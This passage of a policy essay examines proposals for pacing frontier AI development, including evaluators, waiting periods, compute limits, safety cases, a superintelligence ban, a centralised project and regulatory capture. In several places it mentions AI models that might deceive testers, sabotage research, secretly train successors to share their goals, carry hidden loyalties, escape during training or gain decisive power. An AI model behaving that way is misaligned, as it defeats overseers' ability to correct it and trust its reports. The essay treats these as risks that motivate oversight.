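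If Congress chose that last safeguard, its success would depend heavily on the evaluators. A lab could look for one that asked few questions, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to companies, especially when the stakes are high. That would help only if there were enough good evaluators. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't exist yet, and the Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's plan. Aviation regulators have long experience of how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable experience with models that might deceive their testers.

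If a government could block the sale of models that fail a safety test, labs would gain less by skipping the work needed to pass. But the first lab to pass would still get a head start, so labs would race to pass the test. How much safer this makes things depends on how well the test measures danger. Labs that learn to pass a weak test would get official approval without slowing down.

The thresholds could also miss a small company that trains a powerful model, perhaps by copying the abilities of a larger model, because the company earns and spends too little. Anthropic recognises part of this problem and suggests that, as training gets cheaper, a capability threshold should replace or supplement the compute threshold.

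The June plan also focuses on deployment. A company would have to report on risky models it uses internally, but the main penalty would be a ban on deploying further models. But the Hugging Face breach happened during a test inside OpenAI, and automated AI research also happens inside labs. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project supports this in his reply, although he doubts that officials could avoid contested judgment calls while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature.

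### Evaluators inside the labs

A government would need to know what happens inside the labs to enforce rules on their internal work. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, each lab would admit outside evaluators. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the lab kept its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

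Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedding evaluators in labs, because regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors only have an effect because serious government penalties back them. An evaluator invited by a lab can embarrass it but can't make it stop. Karpf's objection applies to Anthropic's present arrangement, since Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators voluntarily. It applies much less to the law Amodei proposed in November, which would require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab and give the government power to act on unacceptable risks.

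In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress undermines trust. Evaluators could make restraint easier by revealing that progress, even without penalties, but evaluators who checked only safety procedures wouldn't reveal it. A lab could also keep its most sensitive work away from evaluators or give them more material than they have time to read, so evaluators would need protected contact with employees who know where to look.

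### A waiting period for new models

In November Amodei also proposed a speed limit. When a lab finished a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones, though it could keep using older models in its research. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Amodei wants to stop models from building their successors without people understanding or taking part in the process.

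Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that starting this in January 2027 would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges. If Anthropic kept up its voluntary 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively.

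A delay of around four months wouldn't greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's model, halving every lab's capability research causes a delay of about that length and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 66%. The comparison is rough because a waiting period slows labs in a different way, and it might reduce the risk more if the delay came late in the takeoff period.

The waiting period would also make a small lead take longer to grow into a large one, because a lab that got ahead could no longer immediately use its new model to help develop the next one. But the lab would still be ahead, and it would have a strong incentive to finish the next model early so that its waiting period started sooner.

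A lab could get around the rule by improving its models in many small steps and arguing that no model was significantly more capable than the last. Lifland's estimate assumes that the rule would apply to every small improvement, so the real delay could be shorter. A lab might also describe capability research as something else, so auditors would have to look at what the model was doing and decide whether it counted as capability research.

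In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a stricter version, under which labs could use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. This would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals. Society would have more warning too, because the public could often use a new model before the lab used it in research. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should find this rule easier to accept than a general slowdown, because if they are right, it won't slow the labs much.

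### Limits on research compute

A more direct approach is to limit how much compute labs use for capability research. AI Futures Project proposed requiring them to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The proposal resembles the common rule in Gan's model because it limits every lab at once and takes away most of each lab's freedom to speed up in response to rivals.

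Gan's figures give a rough idea of what this could achieve. If every lab spends 5% of its compute on capability research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. If only one lab does so, it falls to 65%. The AI Futures Project expects some of the safety research to improve capabilities too, by as much as another 5% of compute would, which would bring the effective share to 10%. At that share, Gan's probability is 52%. By the model's formulas, the takeoff period would last about 33 months at a 5% share and 28 months at 10%, compared with 18 in the race. These figures leave out the benefit of raising safety research from 5% to 25%, so they probably understate how much the proposal would help within the model.

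Labs would have several ways to evade the limits:

- A lab could sell access to an outside company that used its models to generate training data, then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.
- A lab could label capability research as safety research. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project would make labs publish the code and results of the safety work, so that rivals would get any improvements for free.
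- A lab could buy more chips. A limit on shares doesn't limit total compute, so a lab that doubled its compute could double its capability research without breaking the rule.

Requiring publication would cause problems because safety researchers often need to study a lab's latest models, and the lab won't let them use secret code if they must then publish it. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions. It would begin with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it only if the work improved safety. Auditors with extensive access would check how labs used their compute, whistleblowers would be protected, and cheating would carry severe penalties.

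The simplest version would require labs to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They couldn't train new frontier models, so this would amount to a pause. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose one with little preparation. Labs could still prepare data for later training runs, and their human researchers could find ways to run existing models more efficiently. Lifland now wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal, whereas Amodei opposes a pause.

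### A limit on risk

Limits on compute slow safe and dangerous research alike. A government could instead limit risk directly, letting each lab go as fast as it liked if it could show that the risk was low enough. In the AI Futures Project's version, several outside assessors with access similar to an employee's would examine each lab's safety case and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would require each lab to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a limit.

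The AI Futures Project's best-known plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, starts with international coordination and follows with serious domestic regulation. In August 2026, the group described a domestic system of safety cases, partly because American rules might be a more realistic place to start. In its worked example, safety cases cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, a rough guess, while the United States stays ahead of China.

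The example allows each company a roughly 1% risk of catastrophe a month. With three companies at 1% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach 40% after 17 months. A slower takeoff would last longer, so the government would have to lower the monthly limit to keep the total at 40%. By comparison, the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure on an aircraft is one in a billion per flight-hour. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own limit is "enormously high" but expects that labs might find even 1% extremely hard to achieve.

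This system would give labs better incentives than a simple slowdown would. A lab that wanted to go faster would first have to make its work safer, perhaps by monitoring its models more closely or choosing designs whose reasoning people can read. If it caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, it would have a reason to stop using that model instead of just working more slowly. Labs would still compete, but one that found an efficient way to reduce the danger could gain a lead.

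All of this requires the assessors to accurately judge something nobody knows how to measure. Labs would press them to give low estimates, and a lab that understood its own models far better than they did could leave out inconvenient evidence. The AI Futures Project warned in August that a badly run system could replace rules that are harder to game. It also worried that a government could use the assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute limit that applied equally to every company.

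The group has since become more sceptical of pacing by safety cases. Lifland cites a later post whose title calls this "not the right way to pace right now", and he prefers limits on research compute. He similarly disagrees with Amodei, who wants the government to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Safety cases and Amodei's proposal both require someone to decide how much safety is enough. Compute is much easier to measure, so limiting it seems better until assessors can give more trustworthy estimates.

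### A ban on superintelligence

The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

If a ban worked, it would remove the largest prize in the race, because no lab could win by building superintelligence first. Labs would still compete to sell permitted systems, and some would try to get as close to the legal limit as they could, so the definition of that limit would matter a great deal. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the bill would cover AI that already exists. If so, people who want to stop only much more powerful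 systems would have reason to oppose it. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress.

A lab could build a banned system in secret, so a legislature can't enforce a ban by inspecting only finished products. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft international agreement describes how governments could monitor the hardware instead. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Under the agreement, governments would track chips through this supply chain, gather large clusters into monitored sites, and check what people use them for. They would also restrict some kinds of research, because better methods could let someone build a dangerous system with fewer chips.

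Unlike MIRI's international plan, the Sanders and Casar bill is a US measure, so it could close a project in California but couldn't by itself stop a lab abroad or prevent researchers from moving there. Even under an international agreement, hidden chip clusters and research that needs little computing power would remain problems. The reward for breaking a ban is also unusually large, because a lab that succeeded in secret would have no legal competitors at the same level.

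The table below compares the measures. The figure for a limit on risk is the AI Futures Project's own judgment. The other percentages come from Gan's model, in which the race has a 75% probability of catastrophe.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it requires | Effect on the race | How a lab could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies, by their own promise | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No limit on speed; 53.6% even if safety research rises to 25% of compute | Ignore the findings, since there are no penalties |
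| State transparency laws | Frontier developers covered by each state's law | Published tests and safety plans | Makes carelessness more visible | Write a weak safety plan |
| EU AI Act | Providers that offer models in Europe | Incident reports and cooperation with evaluations | Makes violations expensive, but sets no pace | Read the duties narrowly or rely on the research exemption |
| Testing with power to block | Large US developers | Independent evaluation before a model can stay in use | Makes unsafe shortcuts less useful; the first to pass still gains | Find a lenient evaluator or keep the model internal, unless the law covers internal use |
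| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | US frontier labs | A delay before a new model can help build the next | Slows every lab; a four-month delay gives roughly 66% | Split a large improvement into small ones |
| Limits on research compute | US frontier labs | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety | Removes most of the freedom to speed up; roughly 40% to 52% | Disguise capability research or buy more chips |
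| Limit on risk | US frontier labs | A safety case that satisfies outside assessors | Lets safer labs go faster; about 40% | Mislead or pressure the assessors |
| Ban on superintelligence | Anyone under US law | No superintelligence or listed precursors, and a pause in advanced development | Removes the largest prize if it works | Build in secret or move abroad |

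## Would one government-led project be safer than several labs?

A government could end the race among its own labs by merging them or by shutting down all but the leader. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, compares that outcome with having several competing labs. Davidson and Hadshar call development centralised when only one project does pretraining. Several labs under strict rules don't count as centralised, even if each needs official permission for every large training run.

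Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act instead of buying the companies. The Act lets the President control who gets essential supplies and make companies accept contracts needed for national defence. If the government used it to claim most of the country's AI chips, nobody else could train a frontier model. It is unclear whether the Act allows this without the agreement of Congress or the courts.

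### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for a government-led project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps as a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Congress would pay for the chips and power, and officials would have the final say.

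His main argument is that no private company can protect its model weights against an all-out Chinese effort to steal them. If China had the weights, American caution would achieve little, because China would be running the same model with its own precautions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs already, and notes that a congressional advisory commission has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

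Aschenbrenner also thinks superintelligence will be a decisive military weapon, and that chief executives shouldn't command one. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the US government, whereas the labs' own governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". Finally, he expects the most dangerous year to move too fast for ordinary regulation. Someone would have to decide within days, based on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run, while watching what China was doing.

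He isn't confident that a government would do this well, and says his main claim is a forecast. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not it was a good idea. As of December 2026, no such project exists, and the White House has asked the companies to police themselves. The idea has spread beyond national security circles, though. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wants to take AI away from "oligarchs". The R Street Institute opposes government control altogether in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

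Davidson and Hadshar don't think a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs will reduce the number of labs, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two. The government will want to be heavily involved, but it can do that through defence contracts. The leading lab might pull so far ahead that it has no real competitors, but regulators could limit its lead by making it sell its rivals the weights of slightly older models. *Against Aschenbrenner* also criticises Aschenbrenner for not properly considering a pause and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation.

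### Racing at home and with China

A single project would end the competition between American companies. Gan's model implies that a lab with no rivals would choose the same slow pace, and run the same low risk, as labs under a common rule. In the model, merging the labs therefore has no advantage over binding them all to the right rule.

Davidson and Hadshar similarly think regulation could remove much of the harm from racing, so a single project should be compared with well-regulated labs. Teams inside one project might still compete with each other. Rival labs also have reasons to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research and sell systems that customers can trust. They therefore expect less racing in the West under a single project, but perhaps not much less.

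One reader who replied to them had seen no such race to the top. In 2025 he pointed out that customers, including himself, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied to them. OpenAI's decision a year later to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence to the contrary.

A single project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If American labs are six months ahead, they can stop for at most six months before China catches up. If pooling all their compute stretched the lead to a year, a single project could go faster at first, then slow down and spend up to a year on safety when its models became dangerous.

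But China could respond by pooling its own compute. If it gained the same six months, the American lead would return to its original size and both countries would reach the dangerous stage sooner. China might also try harder to steal the American model, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A larger lead also helps only if the project is willing to use it, and a government that had spent trillions of dollars on beating China might find it politically harder to stop than a private lab would. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising would intensify the race with China, though they could be wrong if China lacks the chips to respond.

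### Would one project be slower?

Pooled compute should speed a project up, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. Davidson and Hadshar considered slowness a disadvantage because it would shrink the lead over China. One respondent called this the most important consideration but drew the opposite conclusion, that a massive slowdown would give people more time to solve alignment. Davidson and Hadshar accepted this as reasonable, but didn't want a slowdown that also made the project less competent. Delays caused by procurement rules, for example, don't necessarily lead to more safety research.

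Historical cases don't show how large the effect would be. The Manhattan Project was fast, but it started from almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a government merges companies that are already competing. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy in general. Another reply offered fusion power as a closer case. Many groups were trying different designs in the 1960s, then one faction won most of the government funding for its preferred reactor and progress became very slow. Others in the discussion blamed the delay on magnets and materials that weren't good enough yet.

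### Protecting the weights

A single project would have fewer separate security systems to defend and better access to the intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more attractive target, and might face serious attacks before its defences were ready. It could also have more employees to bribe or blackmail, for example if the government replaced three labs of 100 employees each with a crash programme of 1,000.

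One reply argued that several labs are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three labs, he has to divide his effort, so his chance at each might drop to 33%. His chance of succeeding at least once is $1-0.67^3$, or about 70%. For three labs to be as safe as one, his chance at each would have to fall to about 21%.

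These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently and that any of the three models is worth stealing, but it shows why modest improvements at each lab might not be enough. Davidson and Hadshar replied that several labs don't need to be as secure as one project, only secure enough for the risks at hand. They expect the government could bring two to five labs up to the second-highest level on RAND's five-level security scale, and perhaps the highest. Belfield (2025), writing in 2024, said in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had yet reached even the third level. Davidson and Hadshar say they aren't security experts, and they list this among the ways their conclusion could be wrong.

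### More projects, more chances of a dangerous system

The most developed reply is that each additional project adds risk, even if nobody is racing. It compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned systems. If each project independently has a 5% chance of drawing one, the chance that at least one of five projects does is $1-0.95^5$, or about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project.

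This is a strong argument if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Its proponent thinks one is enough because killing or extorting people is easier than protecting them, so an aligned AI built three months earlier wouldn't help much.

Those who favored several projects answered that more projects also mean more chances of success. If a single project has a 40% chance of solving alignment, there is a 60% chance that nobody has a trustworthy AI. If two of five projects have solved it, somebody has a trustworthy AI and can use it to check the others' systems, or to prove to regulators that safe development is possible, but there are also three misaligned systems. Which case is better depends on whether the two aligned systems can contain the three misaligned ones.

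One defender thought they probably could at present capability levels, but that this might reverse once AI can design weapons that could end civilisation. If so, a government might want several labs now and fewer later. The labs' outcomes also aren't really independent, because labs that train their models in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes. This weakens both the case for merging them and the hope that one will succeed where the others fail.

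There are also options between one project and many. In a later exchange, one participant still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also thought two were probably better than six.

### How one project could lead to a seizure of power

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralising AI development in one project would probably do more harm than good, because a small group might use the project to take permanent control. They see little benefit to offset that danger, since they don't expect a single project to greatly reduce the risk of AI taking over or to make the United States much more likely to beat China.

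One argument against a single project is that it could concentrate power. Competing labs have to sell their best models or lose customers, so the rest of society gets access to nearly the same capabilities. A single project could keep its best model to itself. It could also build in secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases that make a model serve its developers or some small group. Outside experts with comparable models might notice these, but there would be fewer such experts if only one project existed. The project would also be close to the President, who has an army and a police force but normally has to rely on other people to build things and carry out orders, and advanced AI could reduce that reliance.

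Advanced AI could replace the people who might otherwise refuse illegal orders. Aschenbrenner warns that the head of a private lab could stage a coup without the cooperation of its employees, because AI would already be doing most of their work. The same is true of a government project, since army officers can check power by refusing illegal orders only while the army needs them. This weakens his own argument for trusting the government.

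Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The project could build an army of machines, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from developing a rival system. Its governing board, which decides whom the AI obeys, would in effect become a world government. A private company is less likely to get that far, because its government is much stronger at the start and can step in, whereas nobody within the country could do the same to a government project. Forethought still prefers governments to companies in this scenario, since a company's AI might obey only the chief executive, but it wants several governments to share control. Progress may be too slow, or depend too much on outside suppliers, for any project to dominate in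 this way.

How much weight these concerns deserve depends on the size of the other risks. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Suppose centralising would cut that risk by a fifth but increase the risk of a permanent dictatorship by 5 percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Centralising would then increase the overall danger for someone who starts at 10%, since it would reduce the misalignment risk by only 2 points, but it would be safer for someone who starts at the 75% in Gan's baseline, where the reduction is 15 points.

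### Safeguards

Davidson and Hadshar suggest giving the project as little to do as possible. It could do only pretraining and safety testing, then share models nearly as capable as its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Customers would get competing products, and the companies' own experts would have enough access to the models to possibly notice hidden loyalties. The law could also bar the project from lobbying, advertising or investing in the media.

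The weakness of relying on a single project to share its models is that it would have its best model before anyone else and could stop sharing whenever it liked. A lab with competitors sells its models because it would lose money otherwise, but a single project would share them only because of a policy that somebody could change. The authors haven't seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge power.

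Hastings-Woodhouse proposes more detailed internal controls. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. The developers would need a supermajority of the board to approve a safety case before and after pretraining, before using a model inside the project, and before giving it new permissions. Any worried employee could halt a training run immediately, but increasingly senior people would have to approve keeping it halted. One team would audit the safety work and another would estimate the risk. A single project could also adopt one set of thresholds for pausing, without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it.

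These controls are much better suited to preventing accidents than abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety so that it doesn't become too powerful, and she leaves concentration of power out of her proposal. A model that reliably obeyed the President would pass a safety case, even if the President meant to use it against his opponents. Aschenbrenner would involve Congress and have the Senate confirm key officials, unlike in the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret even from the Vice President. That would help at the start, but Congress would have to keep its power over the project as the project grew more powerful.

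Davidson and Hadshar think getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than which one is chosen. Both good versions need a competent government, either to run the project or to regulate the labs. An incompetent government's mistakes would probably be easier to reverse with several labs, because other centres of power would still exist.

### Sharing the project with allies

A project run by several countries could avoid putting one government in control. Belfield ranks three kinds of Western project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

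| | Private | National | US-led with allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race with rivals | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgments, and the arrangement with the most first places isn't necessarily the best choice, because it may not be feasible. The rankings for a national project fit Davidson and Hadshar's worries. The project comes first on security but last on keeping the peace, preventing misuse and not provoking rivals.

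Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) drafts a treaty for such a project, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to build and own a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

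The draft lists nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could make most decisions alone. The most important decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

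With a 52% share, the United States could block anything, but it would need the approval of five other founders to pass a major decision, which is the main limit on its control. Companies could buy only non-voting shares. If they bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only voting shares, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or about 68%, enough to pass the two-thirds test on its own.

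Votes are little use if the host country can seize the computers, so the draft adds physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and each founder's leaders would have a switch that could shut down every data centre. The founders would also split the key to the encrypted weights, perhaps with Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key in a curve that takes six points to determine and gives each founder one point. Any six founders could recover the key, but five would learn nothing about it. This protects a stored model better than a running one, because computers generally have to decrypt the weights to use them. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches, and suggests letting each founder own some of the chips, with the power to destroy only those.

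To make the project less threatening, non-member countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to its AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could buy shares and join, though not as a founder. It might not believe a promise from a project with an American majority. The United States would have to give up some control over a technology it leads, in return for money, talent and secure access to the Dutch machines and Asian factories that its chips depend on.

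*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* considers all such projects less practical than letting people around the world invest in regulated AI companies, especially if AGI is close. But the Forethought draft tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, its author says he has become "more hesitant", partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment. That would weaken the case for giving anyone a monopoly, even a shared one.

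## How could government involvement make things worse?

A government can do harm without taking over the labs. Officials rely on the labs for technical advice, and they may have disputes with a lab that have little to do with how fast it develops AI. The formal models leave out both problems because they assume that whoever sets the common rule knows the best speed and has no other aim.

### Rules that favour the biggest labs

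Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. It can happen without corruption, because much of the cost of complying is the same for large and small firms. Suppose audits, reports and legal advice cost a lab $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion, but 4% for one that earns $500 million. The larger lab could easily gain more from having fewer rivals than it spends on compliance.

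Legislators can exempt small companies, as Anthropic's proposal would, but a growing company eventually has to cross the threshold. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's plan, compares the audits and evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. OpenAI's plan doesn't say where the threshold would be or who would pay. At Anthropic's thresholds, compliance looks affordable, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can pay for an audit. The cost of chips will keep out far more competitors than the cost of compliance.

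Labs could also influence what regulators measure. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models, to work with the labs on how to measure recursive self-improvement, using measurements the labs supply. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and that this influence would last longer than any influence over the statute. Even if Congress wrote a neutral law, industry could still shape how it is applied. Khan would let the labs contribute, but would have CAISI publish its methods, get them independently checked and keep the final say.

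Karpf worries that evaluators working inside Anthropic would not stay independent. He keeps seeing the company advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an evaluator earns a fifth as much for analysing the same data, he expects the evaluator to apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, he expects the money to come from people who have also invested heavily in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts until the company collapsed. METR has a better record so far, since it publicly questioned Anthropic's claim to be below its own warning threshold. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

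Some critics who accuse the labs of capture object to their motives, and others to the effects of their proposals. The Trump administration was talking about motive when it described the labs' request for an antitrust exemption as moat-digging. Karpf is mainly concerned with effect. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine, though not strong enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. But he objects that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so its rivals would have to change more than it would. Terry similarly notes that Anthropic had already adopted some of the rules Amodei proposed in November. Axios reported in December that Trump's adviser David Sacks had called those proposals "regulatory capture", which could refer to either motive or effect.

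A rule's effect depends on details that anyone can check in a bill, such as who chooses the evaluators and who pays them. We can't judge the rule by a company's motive for proposing it, because a company can propose a sensible rule for cynical reasons or sincerely propose one that happens to protect the company.

The critics also want opposite remedies. The administration prefers voluntary promises like the White House Accord. Karpf wants government enforcement backed by the threat of severe fines, and agrees with a former chair of the FTC that the agency could already do much more to hold labs liable for harm. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation. If Karpf and Noah are right, the danger of capture is a reason to have someone other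 than the labs write a tougher law, rather than a reason to leave the labs alone.

Even a rule captured by the labs it regulates might slow the race. In Gan's model, labs race less intensely when there are fewer of them, so a rule that kept rivals out could reduce the danger while raising prices and concentrating power. Someone who mainly fears catastrophe should worry more about labs influencing what counts as dangerous, because a weak definition wouldn't slow them down.

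### Minimum standards that lower safety

A rule can also backfire without regulatory capture. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build a product one after the other. A general developer creates an AI model and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it, for example for use in hospitals, and makes it safer. The paper assumes that safer products earn more and that the companies share the revenue.

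In the simplest version, with an equal split, the profits are

$$U_G=\tfrac12\beta_1-\beta_0^2,\qquad U_D=\tfrac12\beta_1-(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

where $G$ is the general developer and $D$ is the specialist. Each company pays for the safety it adds, and each extra bit costs more than the last. Without any rule, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

Suppose the government requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.49, which is lower than its current level. The developer can now spend nothing on safety and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. That costs the specialist $0.49^2=0.2401$, slightly less than its 0.245 share of the revenue, so it stays in business. The developer also gets 0.245, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The product's safety drops to 0.49.

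The table shows what the model's formulas give for this rule and some alternatives.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.372 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

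Any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this example. The fall from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but at the lower end of that range safety drops by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard on the specialist will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They also find the effect in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

A government can avoid the problem by setting the specialist's standard above the level the companies would reach on their own. In this example, that works up to a safety level of 2, beyond which the companies can't cover their costs and nobody makes the product. But the developer takes nearly all the profit. Standards for both companies work better, and the last row shows that both can earn more while making a safer product. A simple promise wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had added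 its 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised. The rule makes the promise believable, which gives companies an honest reason to ask for binding regulation.

For frontier AI, the result is mainly evidence against regulating particular uses while leaving general models alone. It is weaker evidence against proposals to test or slow frontier labs, because those apply to the general developer. The theoretical model also assumes that a specialist can make up for whatever safety work the developer skips. A hospital software company might be able to filter out bad medical advice, but it can't fix an AI model that escapes during training.

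### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Even a well-designed rule gives officials power over a lab that they might use for other purposes. A dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War, shows how quickly this could happen. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a detailed, mostly undisputed history of the dispute.

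US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department still gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers hadn't written existing surveillance law with AI in mind.

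On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without its restrictions. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other vendors had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

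Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the phase-out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The department justified the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, writing that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, the memo's author emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

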